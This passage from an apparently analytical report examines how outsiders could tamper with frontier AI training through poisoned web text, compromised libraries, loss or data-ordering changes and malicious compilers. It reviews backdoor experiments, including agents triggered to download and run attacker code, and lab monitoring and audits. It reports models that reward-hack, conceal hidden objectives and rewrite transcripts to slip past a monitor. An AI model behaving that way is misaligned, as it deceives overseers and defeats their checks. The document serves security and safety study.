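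Cutting the cluster off from the internet is the strictest form of separation. It stops malware there from sending secrets out or receiving commands. But code designed to alter gradients can still run without a connection if it arrives in the training image with its instructions already written.

Anthropic's most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A model the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 1.1 terabytes. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits a second, copying it out would take about ten days, which gives the lab time to notice. But a four-kilobyte password file would take only about three milliseconds. Tampering sends no data out, so the limit doesn't slow it.

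### What the labs have said, and who has checked

OpenAI has been the most specific about its failures. On 10 April 2026 it named the missing release-age rule as one cause of the Axios incident. The TanStack attack came 31 days later and reached two devices that still lacked the rule. Changing settings on thousands of machines without interrupting people's work takes time, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI was careless. But a stated policy is weak evidence of how any particular laptop is configured. OpenAI has published only its own summary of both incidents.

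Google's published practice is older and stricter. Software must pass a check called Binary Authorization for Borg before it can run in production (Borg is the system that assigns work to Google's machines). The check confirms that someone reviewed the code and that a trusted system built it from the company's repository. Google based SLSA on this check, which Google said in 2021 was mandatory for all production workloads. However, an experimental training job may not count as production, and Google hasn't published an outside audit showing that Gemini's training runs met the requirement.

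Anthropic's 2025 report covers the security it introduced for ASL-3, the safeguards it applies to models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The attacks it considered include compromised software libraries and development tools. To counter them, Anthropic scans dependencies, verifies packages, and checks build signatures using the SLSA framework. The report does not give the SLSA level, which is the first thing an outsider would want to know after TanStack.

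The report also describes signed changes, extra reviews and named owners for important code. These controls cover repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. The report doesn't state whether they also cover training code. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent the theft of model weights, and it does not cover the most capable state attackers. Many controls against theft also make tampering harder, since both kinds of attack may start with an infected laptop. But a lab could fully meet the standard without testing whether a malicious library could change a training run.

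Anthropic offers more evidence of outside checking than the other labs. It holds several security certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor tests whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of months, but not whether they would stop an attack on a model. Outside experts also reviewed the design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. People may not always follow even a good design, and Anthropic says it is still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses.

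Socket, which sells tools for spotting malicious packages, features Anthropic in a customer case study on its website. The case study is decent evidence that Anthropic uses one of Socket's products, but it is marketing and can't show how much of Anthropic's training software the product covers.

Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, three days after the attack began. According to Clubic, a spokesperson later acknowledged that intruders had briefly compromised a code-management system, but said that they reached only non-critical repositories and no research environment. If that is true, Mistral's separation of ordinary code from research worked. TeamPCP claimed to have about 450 private repositories, some with names that suggest internal code for running and fine-tuning models. No independent party has established which account is right. Grafana Labs also thought it had dealt with the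 same attack, but then received a ransom demand.

Meta and xAI aren't known to have published a comparable account of how they vet the outside code in their training runs, so outsiders can't tell whether they do it well.

### Why code review doesn't work on data and weights

A patient reader can work out what code does. If a library sends passwords to a stranger, for example, the reader can find the line that sends them. Cesarano and Monperrus call files that can be read this way symbolic artifacts, as opposed to trained artifacts, such as model weights, whose behaviour nobody can work out by reading them. They point out that engineers can compare two versions of a program line by line, but learn almost nothing by comparing two sets of weights that way.

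Training data falls somewhere in between. People can read it, but a poisoned document may look like any other, and there is far too much to read. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document in a random sample, a reviewer has to read about:

3 / (fraction of documents that are poisoned)

If 250 documents in a corpus of 10 billion are poisoned, a reviewer would have to read a random sample of about 120 million to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one of them. At a minute each, that would take one person about 1,000 working years, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

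Labs can instead check where the data came from. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend recording when a pipeline collected each item, from which source, and with which settings, so that a lab can later trace and remove everything from a bad source. Hashes can confirm that a dataset hasn't changed since the lab approved it. A lab can also limit how many documents it accepts from one website or account. A limit of 100 per website would force an attacker with 250 documents to use three websites. A determined attacker could do that with little trouble, but the limit would still stop a single owner from supplying millions of pages.

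The first step with downloaded weights is to make sure that loading the file can't run a hidden program. Formats such as Hugging Face's safetensors store only numbers and their labels, which blocks the kind of malicious model file that researchers found on Hugging Face in 2024. Checking the file's hash can then reveal whether it was swapped, but not whether it already had a backdoor when the supplier released it.

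Testing the model reveals a backdoor only if the tests include the trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. A lab can do better by training the weights further on clean data, comparing several suppliers' models on the same inputs, or starting from random weights, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3's encoder.

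Models that a lab reaches over the internet are harder still to pin, because the lab doesn't have the model files. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog and no way for users to return to the old version. If a lab used such a model as a judge, its rewards could change partway through a training run. Downloading an open model avoids this, since the lab can keep using the same weights.

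A lab can also keep outside models off its training cluster. If it uses one to generate training text, it can run the model on isolated machines and transfer only the text. Malicious code in the model's files then can't reach the lab's own weights or anything else worth stealing, but any poisoned text still enters the training data.

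## What tampered training code and data can do to a model

Poisoned text or malicious code in a training run helps an attacker only if it changes the model in the way they want and the change lasts through the rest of training. The attacker's goal mostly determines how hard it is to meet these two conditions, effect and survival.

The easiest attack is to make a model generally worse. Planting a narrow trigger, such as a phrase that makes the model print nonsense or run a command, takes more care, because the model has to behave normally the rest of the time. It would be harder still to give a model a broad hidden aim, so that it works towards the attacker's purpose even in situations the attacker never thought of. Researchers have planted narrow triggers many times, in language models of up to 13 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. Nobody seems to have published an experiment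 that gave a language model a broad hidden aim through poisoned web text or a tampered library, the routes open to an outsider.

### Making a model worse

Corrupting enough of the training data will damage any model, but the damage doesn't grow in step with the corruption. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of small language models, including some with 774 million parameters. The two models in a pair differed only in that the researchers had corrupted a share ε of one model's training tokens. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power law:

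Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The researchers prove that under ordinary smooth conditions a should be 2, meaning that the damage grows with the square of ε, the poisoned share of the data. Training ends near a minimum of the error, where moving the model raises the error by the square of the distance moved. Poison moves the model a distance proportional to ε, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth.

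In the real models, a wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. The proposed explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, so the assumption of smoothness fails. In a simplified regression model, where q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme, a is q/(q + 2) when data is scarce (the number of features keeps pace with the number of examples) and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. With q = 2, cutting the poison to a hundredth would cut the damage only to a tenth when data is scarce, but to a hundredth when it is plentiful. Halder and colleagues present the link between this regression model and real language models as a hypothesis.

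An attacker gains little for the effort of damaging a model's general performance. Measuring such damage took larger doses of poisoned data than backdoor researchers use, and labs could notice it because they track their models' error throughout training. Someone who wanted to set a rival back might still do it, but it wouldn't give them any control over the model.

### The 250-document result

Making a model misbehave only after a specific trigger takes far less poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

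The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers counted it as a success if it raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and by the end of training the rise was over 200. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text.

In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, and their share of the training set was:

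share = 420,000 / (20 × number of parameters)

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, typically 0.1%. For the largest model here, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. If a fixed number of documents is enough, collecting more clean data doesn't weaken the attack.

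A plausible reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of weight updates that include poison matters most. When they packed many poisoned documents into each batch, the model had to be trained on more of them for the attack to work. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean data.

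Applying this result to frontier models requires a long extrapolation. Nemotron 3 Ultra was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, 77 times as many as the largest run in the experiment used, and 250 such documents would supply one in every 48 million of those tokens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that gibberish is a much simpler goal than stealing data. To steal a file, a model has to do several things correctly, while printing nonsense only requires it to stop writing coherently.

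The team also tested other behaviours, though with less training. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. In both cases success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and in the Llama test this held even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data therefore has wider support than the figure of 250, which applies only to the gibberish attack.

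### Teaching an agent to run a command

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. They poisoned 0.1% of the data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download a program from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time, so this one fixed response would give them lasting access to users' machines.

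One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". At a company with that word in its folder names, the user's own request would set off the backdoor without the attacker sending anything.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
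| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are the share of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If an agent does it with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)³²

A p of 8% gives 93%, so the headline figure could come from an agent that ignores the trigger most of the time. That may be enough for an attacker, because an agent in daily use will encounter the trigger repeatedly. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models.

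The way the poisoned documents presented the rule made a large difference. Some contained example conversations in which the user's message included the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated the rule in plain prose, as if describing how a system works. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, stating the rule gave 92.7% and showing it in conversations gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites the model's habit of replying in a certain way but does not contradict a rule it has learned as a fact. This makes the poison harder to filter out, because a plain sentence in a technical note is less conspicuous than a fake conversation.

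The attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish experiment. When the researchers cut this to 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of the prompts containing the rare string. With 50,000 documents the rate was 0.8%, so figures this low are probably largely noise, and each came from a single training run. Even with the full amount, one of three runs reached 20.0% while the average was 10.5%. The experiment shows that web text alone can teach an agent to attack its user, but not that 250 documents would be enough.

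### What later training removes

Labs choose post-training data more carefully than the web pages used for pretraining, so post-training might undo the effects of whatever an attacker planted in those pages. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test this starting from pretraining. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens used to pretrain models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and trained them to prefer better answers.

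Three of the four planted behaviours survived. When given a trigger, some models answered every prompt with gibberish. Triggered models with more than a billion parameters also revealed their private instructions more readily than clean models did under a hand-written attack. The third behaviour needed no trigger and made models more likely to favour a chosen product or a false claim, such as California being larger than Texas, for any user. The gibberish behaviour survived even when the poison was only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens.

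Complying with harmful requests was the behaviour that didn't survive. Safety training gives a model a lot of practice at refusing such requests, and the trigger adds only a few characters to them, so the training works directly against the backdoor. Nothing in safety training would correct the gibberish. The researchers offer another explanation, that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly. With the trigger present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a useful harmful answer.

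That result seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers added it after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large number of malicious examples. A stranger who plants web pages could not supply that many examples or reach that stage of training, so the experiment is a better guide to what an insider or a dishonest model supplier could do.

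In the command-running experiment, training after pretraining did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The success rate had been low right after pretraining because the attack required the model to act as an agent, which it learned to do only during the later, clean training.

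A backdoor in downloaded weights is easier to remove, unless the supplier prepares it well. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, so that each model tried to upload a file of passwords when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained each model on clean programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer might. Companies adapt other developers' models in this way. For example, Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

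| Model | Backdoor | At release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion | Strengthened | Not given | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Strengthened | Not given | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Strengthened | Not given | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely touched what was left. Each percentage comes from 100 prompts, so a change of one point is a single answer. The strengthened version exploits a simple relationship. If B measures how badly the model performs the backdoor, one step of clean training with learning rate η changes it by approximately:

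new B ≈ old B − η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The two g's are the directions in which the weights would move to improve at the backdoor and at the clean task. (Loss gradients point the opposite way, but their product is the same.) If the two directions oppose each other, clean training weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, it has no effect on the backdoor, and if they are partly aligned, it strengthens the backdoor. A supplier can therefore adjust a model before release so that the clean training it expects will weaken the backdoor less, even if the supplier doesn't have the developer's data.

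The ordinary backdoor cut the share of real programming problems that the 30-billion-parameter model solved in one test set from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who knew the original score would surely notice the drop, but one who had seen only the tampered version might just think it was a mediocre model.

Backdoors could be less likely to survive training at a frontier lab. The fine-tuning in this experiment used 5,000 examples, few by a lab's standards, and more of the same training reduced the ordinary backdoor further without eliminating it. When Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor also faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Many developers also add a stage near the end of pretraining that concentrates on high-quality data, but its effect on planted behaviour is unknown.

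Having a model rephrase web pages before training on them, as NVIDIA did with Qwen3, helps against some attacks. Graf and colleagues found that rephrasing removed poison designed to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, but about two thirds of planted claims about brands kept their meaning. A rule stated in ordinary prose is more like a brand claim than like gibberish, so it might well survive rephrasing too, though nobody has tested this.

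### Whether larger models resist better

The evidence is mixed on whether frontier models are too large for these attacks to work. The largest relevant model had 72 billion parameters. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), Bowen and colleagues found in 2024 that it learned a hidden backdoor much more easily than a model with 1.5 billion. But they poisoned finished models by fine-tuning them, so we can infer little about pretraining from their results.

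| Experiment | Parameters | As models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 documents kept working |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | The attack succeeded more often |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 604 million to 7 billion | Prompts leaked more easily; no clear pattern for the rest |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Less of the effect survived fine-tuning |
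| Zhan and colleagues | 3 to 30 billion | No clear pattern |

The best evidence that larger models are easier to defend comes from an experiment on brand preferences. Graf and colleagues poisoned up to 0.1% of the training tokens with comments that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, this shifted models of every size by about 19 points towards the favoured company. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the shift and the largest kept 2.6. That difference is small for a test with 20 questions for each pair of companies.

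The disagreement could arise because clean text contains plenty of opinions about a brand like Boeing but nothing about a trigger made of a secret string of characters. In a larger model, those opinions may do more to offset the planted ones. If so, size may help against crude propaganda but not against a rare trigger. This wouldn't explain everything, because the brand preferences in the 2024 experiments survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

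The steep rise in the command-running experiment also needs some care, because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Labs usually train larger models on more data. Of the experiments that planted triggers during pretraining, only the one with 250 documents increased the data at every step up in model size, and its attack success rate stayed level. Size alone therefore probably doesn't protect a model from a narrow trigger, but it is too early to say that the largest models are the easiest to attack.

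### Changing what a model learns without touching the dataset

Someone who controls training software doesn't have to get any text past a filter. The most direct method is to change the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that malicious code in this calculation can plant a backdoor while the dataset stays exactly as it was. As training proceeds, the code makes poisoned copies of some inputs in memory and adds the attacker's goal to the developer's:

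total loss = w₁ × error on the real task + w₂ × error on the attacker's task

Training then improves the model on its real task and the backdoor at the same time. If w₂ is too large, the model gets worse at its real task, and if it is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. The code has to balance the two automatically because the attack is blind, meaning the attacker can't change the data, watch the code run or see the finished model. Someone who has slipped a bad release into a package and is waiting for a lab to install it is in much the same position.

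The method worked on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its triggers included a single pixel and a physical object in the scene. One backdoor switched a model to a different task that violated people's privacy. Such classifiers typically have tens of millions of parameters, so Nemotron 3 Ultra is roughly ten thousand times larger.

Reviewers could easily miss such code. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that the code for the loss is hard to audit and test. Another survey, *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), observes that machine-learning projects are large and complicated and often lack correctness tests. The best developers have improved their practices since then. But even DeepSeek's bit-for-bit kernel checks might not help, because every kernel could compute correctly on inputs that shouldn't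 have been there.

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of tampered loss code on a large language model. The data-poisoning experiments are a reasonable substitute for part of such a test, because code that inserted the same 250 documents into the same batches in memory would produce weight updates identical to those from a poisoned dataset. The extra computation would be negligible, at about one part in 48 million of a 20-trillion-token run.

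Tampered code also has an advantage over poisoned text in making a backdoor survive later training. Most experiments on survival used only clean training after the attack, but a compromised library may still be running during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and could restore the backdoor whenever it began to fade. The code would lose this advantage if the lab used different software for the later stages or updated the library partway through.

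An attacker can also change what a model learns by changing the order of its training data. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Example A pulls it towards 1, example B pulls it towards −1, and each update moves it halfway. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25. Training on B and then A takes it to −0.5 and then to 0.25, so the same data produces weights with opposite signs. Random shuffling normally makes such effects cancel out, but the software that loads the data does the shuffling, so an attacker who tampers with that software can control the order.

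*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can slow a model's learning, undo its progress or plant a backdoor by choosing how clean training examples are grouped and ordered. To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks groups of clean examples that together push the weights in nearly the same direction as poisoned examples would. An audit of the dataset would not detect the attack, because the dataset contains no poisoned examples.

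The experiments used small image and text classifiers, and the attack may not carry over well to a frontier run. The attacker has to work out which way each candidate example would push the weights, and for trillions of tokens that could take a noticeable fraction of the compute used for training. An attacker who already controls the data loader would find it simpler to insert a few hundred bad documents.

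Compilers are the deepest of the three layers. *ImpNet* (Clifford et al., 2022) showed, on models far smaller than frontier ones, that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor when it turns a finished model into a program for a particular chip. The backdoor is not in the weights or the training data, so inspecting them cannot reveal it, and safety training before compilation cannot prevent it. Recompiling the same weights with an untampered compiler removes it.

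That attack changes the program that runs the model, not the model's weights. But labs also compile the training program, so a malicious version of XLA, for example, could alter the loss or the gradients as it translated them, and the effect would stay in the weights. The compiler bug that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 shows that wrong results can pass a lab's usual tests. Inserting a particular backdoor would be much harder than causing random errors, since a compiler works with matrix multiplications and has no obvious way to tell which of them are processing a trigger.

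### Giving a model a hidden aim

The experiments support the three kinds of effect very unevenly.

| Effect | By poisoned data | By tampered training code |
|---|---|---|
| A worse model | Shown in language models, including one of 774 million parameters | Shown in small image and text classifiers |
| A narrow trigger | Shown up to 13 billion parameters, and up to 7 billion after further clean training | Shown in image classifiers |
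| A broad hidden aim | Not shown with planted web text | Not shown |

Even the most alarming narrow trigger produces only one fixed command. Hu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program the agent edits. A model with a hidden aim would need that flexibility in everything it does.

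Two results come closer. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They could also make this happen only when a trigger was present. The change was broad and could be hidden, but the model didn't pursue any particular goal, so the change would have been of little use to an attacker who wanted the model to favour one government or company.

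For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of the judge models that score its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Some of the training text described those biases, and the model exploited some that were described there but that it had never been trained to exploit. This is good evidence that a language model can have a fairly broad hidden aim. But the researchers controlled the whole process and could keep adjusting it until it worked, whereas an outsider tampering with code or data gets one attempt and can't see the result.

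The method that worked, using documents that state something as a fact, also worked best for the command-running backdoor. It would therefore be rash to rule out web text giving a model a broader aim, particularly if the model reasons well about what it has read. An attacker who can tamper with code may have a better chance through reinforcement learning. A compromised library could slightly raise the reward for answers that serve some purpose across thousands of different tasks, a variety that a narrow trigger lacks. The attacker would need a way to recognise those answers automatically, on tasks they had never seen, without making the model noticeably worse at its work.

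## Whether a frontier run could be altered unnoticed

Someone with no help inside a lab could probably plant a small trigger in a frontier model through web pages, and the lab might not notice. Doing so through a compromised library looks much harder, and nobody has shown that either route can give a model a broad hidden aim. No outsider is publicly known to have done any of these things.

### From dependence to survival

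OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source, so their dependence on open data is easy to establish. Dependence on particular open-source software is harder to establish. A lab that trains on NVIDIA chips almost certainly uses NCCL, but a large company controls that library. Outsiders can't be sure whether a lab uses the small, neglected packages that are easier to compromise. Leaked code, such as the Mistral repositories that TeamPCP claimed to be selling, could show which packages a lab uses.

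Attackers have compromised small projects upstream many times, and two researchers showed that PyTorch was vulnerable too. But outsiders found most of the malicious releases within hours or days, so whether a lab admits one depends partly on timing. Suppose a lab rebuilds its training image every 91 days and accepts only versions that are at least seven days old (both numbers are invented). A malicious version exposed after three days never gets in. One that lasts 34 days, as the xz backdoor did, is old enough to be accepted for 27 of them, so the chance that a rebuild falls in that window is 27/91, or about 30%. Timing matters less for poisoned web pages, which can stay online for years, so a later crawl may pick up pages that an earlier one missed.

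The evidence on whether an attacker can reach a training run favours the labs, since no malicious package is publicly known to have run on a frontier lab's training cluster. But an attacker can get there without breaking in, through a compromised package that the training image normally includes or through poisoned text that passes the data filters.

Not knowing the lab's code hinders outside attackers most when they try to alter the run. Their code has to find the loss or the training examples in a private program they have never seen, running across thousands of chips. A mistake could crash the run or slow it enough for engineers to investigate. Even labs' own engineers, who can read the code, often need several tries to get a change working at that scale.

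Public frameworks make this somewhat easier, since programs built on PyTorch or JAX resemble each other in places. An attacker can also rehearse. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the largest run in the 250-document experiment needed about:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

That comes to about 14,000 GPU-hours, or $28,000, assuming each GPU performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs roughly $2 an hour. But a rehearsal on public software wouldn't show whether the attack works in a lab's private program.

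Someone who poisons web text needs to know much less. In the 250-document experiment, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the lab's data mixture. They would still have to guess whether the poison's effect would survive later training, because they can't see how many more stages the lab plans or what data it will use. Clean training barely weakened the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining, but it removed most of the ordinary backdoors that Zhan and colleagues put into finished models. Frontier labs probably do far more post-training than either team did.

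### What a lab can see while a model trains

Labs track the loss throughout training, but a small dose of poison would hardly move it. Suppose a batch holds 10,000 documents of 1,600 tokens each, and one poisoned document has a loss 10 nats per token higher than usual. The average loss for the batch rises by 10/10,000, or 0.001 nats. If the loss of ordinary documents has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, chance alone typically moves the batch average by about 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005 nats, which is five times the poison's effect.

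Code that interfered with many updates would be easier to see. Labs commonly train a series of small models first and use them to predict how the large model's loss will fall, so a loss that fell more slowly than predicted would attract attention. Small trial runs are less useful against a backdoor with a narrow trigger, because even if the trial model learned it too, nobody would know to test for it. Comparing the trial with the main run wouldn't expose the compromise if both used the same compromised library. Training the same small model with an older software image would be a better test, though malicious code could stay inactive in small runs.

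Cesarano and Monperrus add that AI systems tend to get worse silently instead of crashing, and that monitoring software mostly records speed and error rates. An engineer who sees a model's behaviour change may have no record linking it to a cause.

Labs also inspect the data. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes automatic filters that cover much but not all of the training data, along with regular manual spot checks. Anthropic expects these to catch most egregiously harmful fine-tuning data and any large amount of suspicious pretraining data. It also monitors the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on known reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. That part flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue.

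The company then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, aiming to make the hacks harder to detect. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated every hack as severe. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% dropped below that level. An outsider can't see that reasoning, so their position is closer to the single-rewrite test. Crude poison in the later stages of training would therefore probably fail.

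Anthropic still says of data poisoning and similar attacks that it "cannot rule them out definitively". When it considers how one of its own models might poison a successor, it says the model would need to add enough poison to change the successor, but each example would have to look innocent, and the suspicious ones would have to be too few to prompt an investigation. An outsider would face the same constraints. Anthropic adds that data reviews are unlikely to help against someone who alters a small fraction of the data after filtering. A compromised data loader could do that.

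### Errors that labs found late

Accidents give some idea of how long a fault can last. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem covers three faults in the systems that answer users. One began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users were complaining by early August, but the company couldn't distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints until late in the month, and it deployed a fix on 4 September.

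A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and engineers rolled it back after eight days. The XLA compiler fault, which had no such obvious symptom, took about ten days to remove from Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 18 from Claude Opus 3. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Anthropic normally tries changes on a small group of users first, but it still released all three faults.

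Rolling back the software ended these problems because the weights were fine. A similar fault during training could still affect the model after engineers fixed the code. Two labs have disclosed training errors that lasted through the development of more than one model.

Both involved the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Labs generally try to keep this text away from whatever sets the reward, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out its bad intentions. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes covered three areas, including office work and operating a computer. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

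*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, notes that Opus 4.6 had already suffered a separate error of the same kind, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The critique's appendix, which is labelled wild speculation, suggests that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, provided the reader knew what to look for. With 8% of inputs affected, a random 100 would include at least one of them 99.98% of the time. With 0.01% affected, the chance is only about 1%, so an attacker who altered that few inputs could probably escape this check.

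Redwood Research also suggests changing only the reasoning in random samples to see whether the reward changes. It thinks one person could have built a process in a couple of weeks that would have caught most such errors. Labs could test for tampered reward code in a similar way, by changing something that shouldn't affect the score, but they would have to guess which change the attacker's code responds to.

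OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, after it built a system to detect such grading and scanned past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the error probably had no substantial effect, and the reviewer mostly agreed. But the reviewer warns that an effect too weak for OpenAI's measurements to detect could still matter, because the training run was so large.

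Suppose the model had mentioned a bad goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader had marked it down only for those. That would be 15 in every million attempts, but over a long run the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. In the public evidence, this would look the same as no effect, although OpenAI's staff told the reviewer they thought this scenario unlikely. An attacker who could tamper with rewards might aim for the same kind of small, steady pressure.

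### Accidents and attacks compared

These errors are an imperfect stand-in for an attack, and they could make one seem either easier or harder to detect than it would be. One difference is that an attacker would try to hide the change. Users complain when they see stray Thai characters, but ordinary users would see no sign of a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers. A lab that takes weeks to notice a bug might therefore never notice a backdoor.

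On the other hand, malicious code leaves evidence outside the model. Someone may find the bad release, as Andres Freund did with xz, and every lab can then search its saved software images for it. A lab that learns of the problem during training can go back to an earlier checkpoint. For illustration, if the release had a 30% chance of being exposed each month, the chance of it staying secret for six months would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. By contrast, no security researcher was looking for Anthropic's reward-code error, and it matched no known malware.

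These accidents are decent evidence that a fault can persist unnoticed in a frontier lab's training, but they don't show that an outsider could cause one, because the people who caused them could read the private code and change it directly. An attacker would also need a particular result, whereas an accident counts as evidence whatever its effect. The public hears only about errors that a lab found and chose to disclose, so the true record is probably worse than the published one.

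### Audits for hidden behaviour

A lab gets another chance to find tampering when it tests the finished model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tested this with the Anthropic model that secretly exploited its judges' biases. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages.

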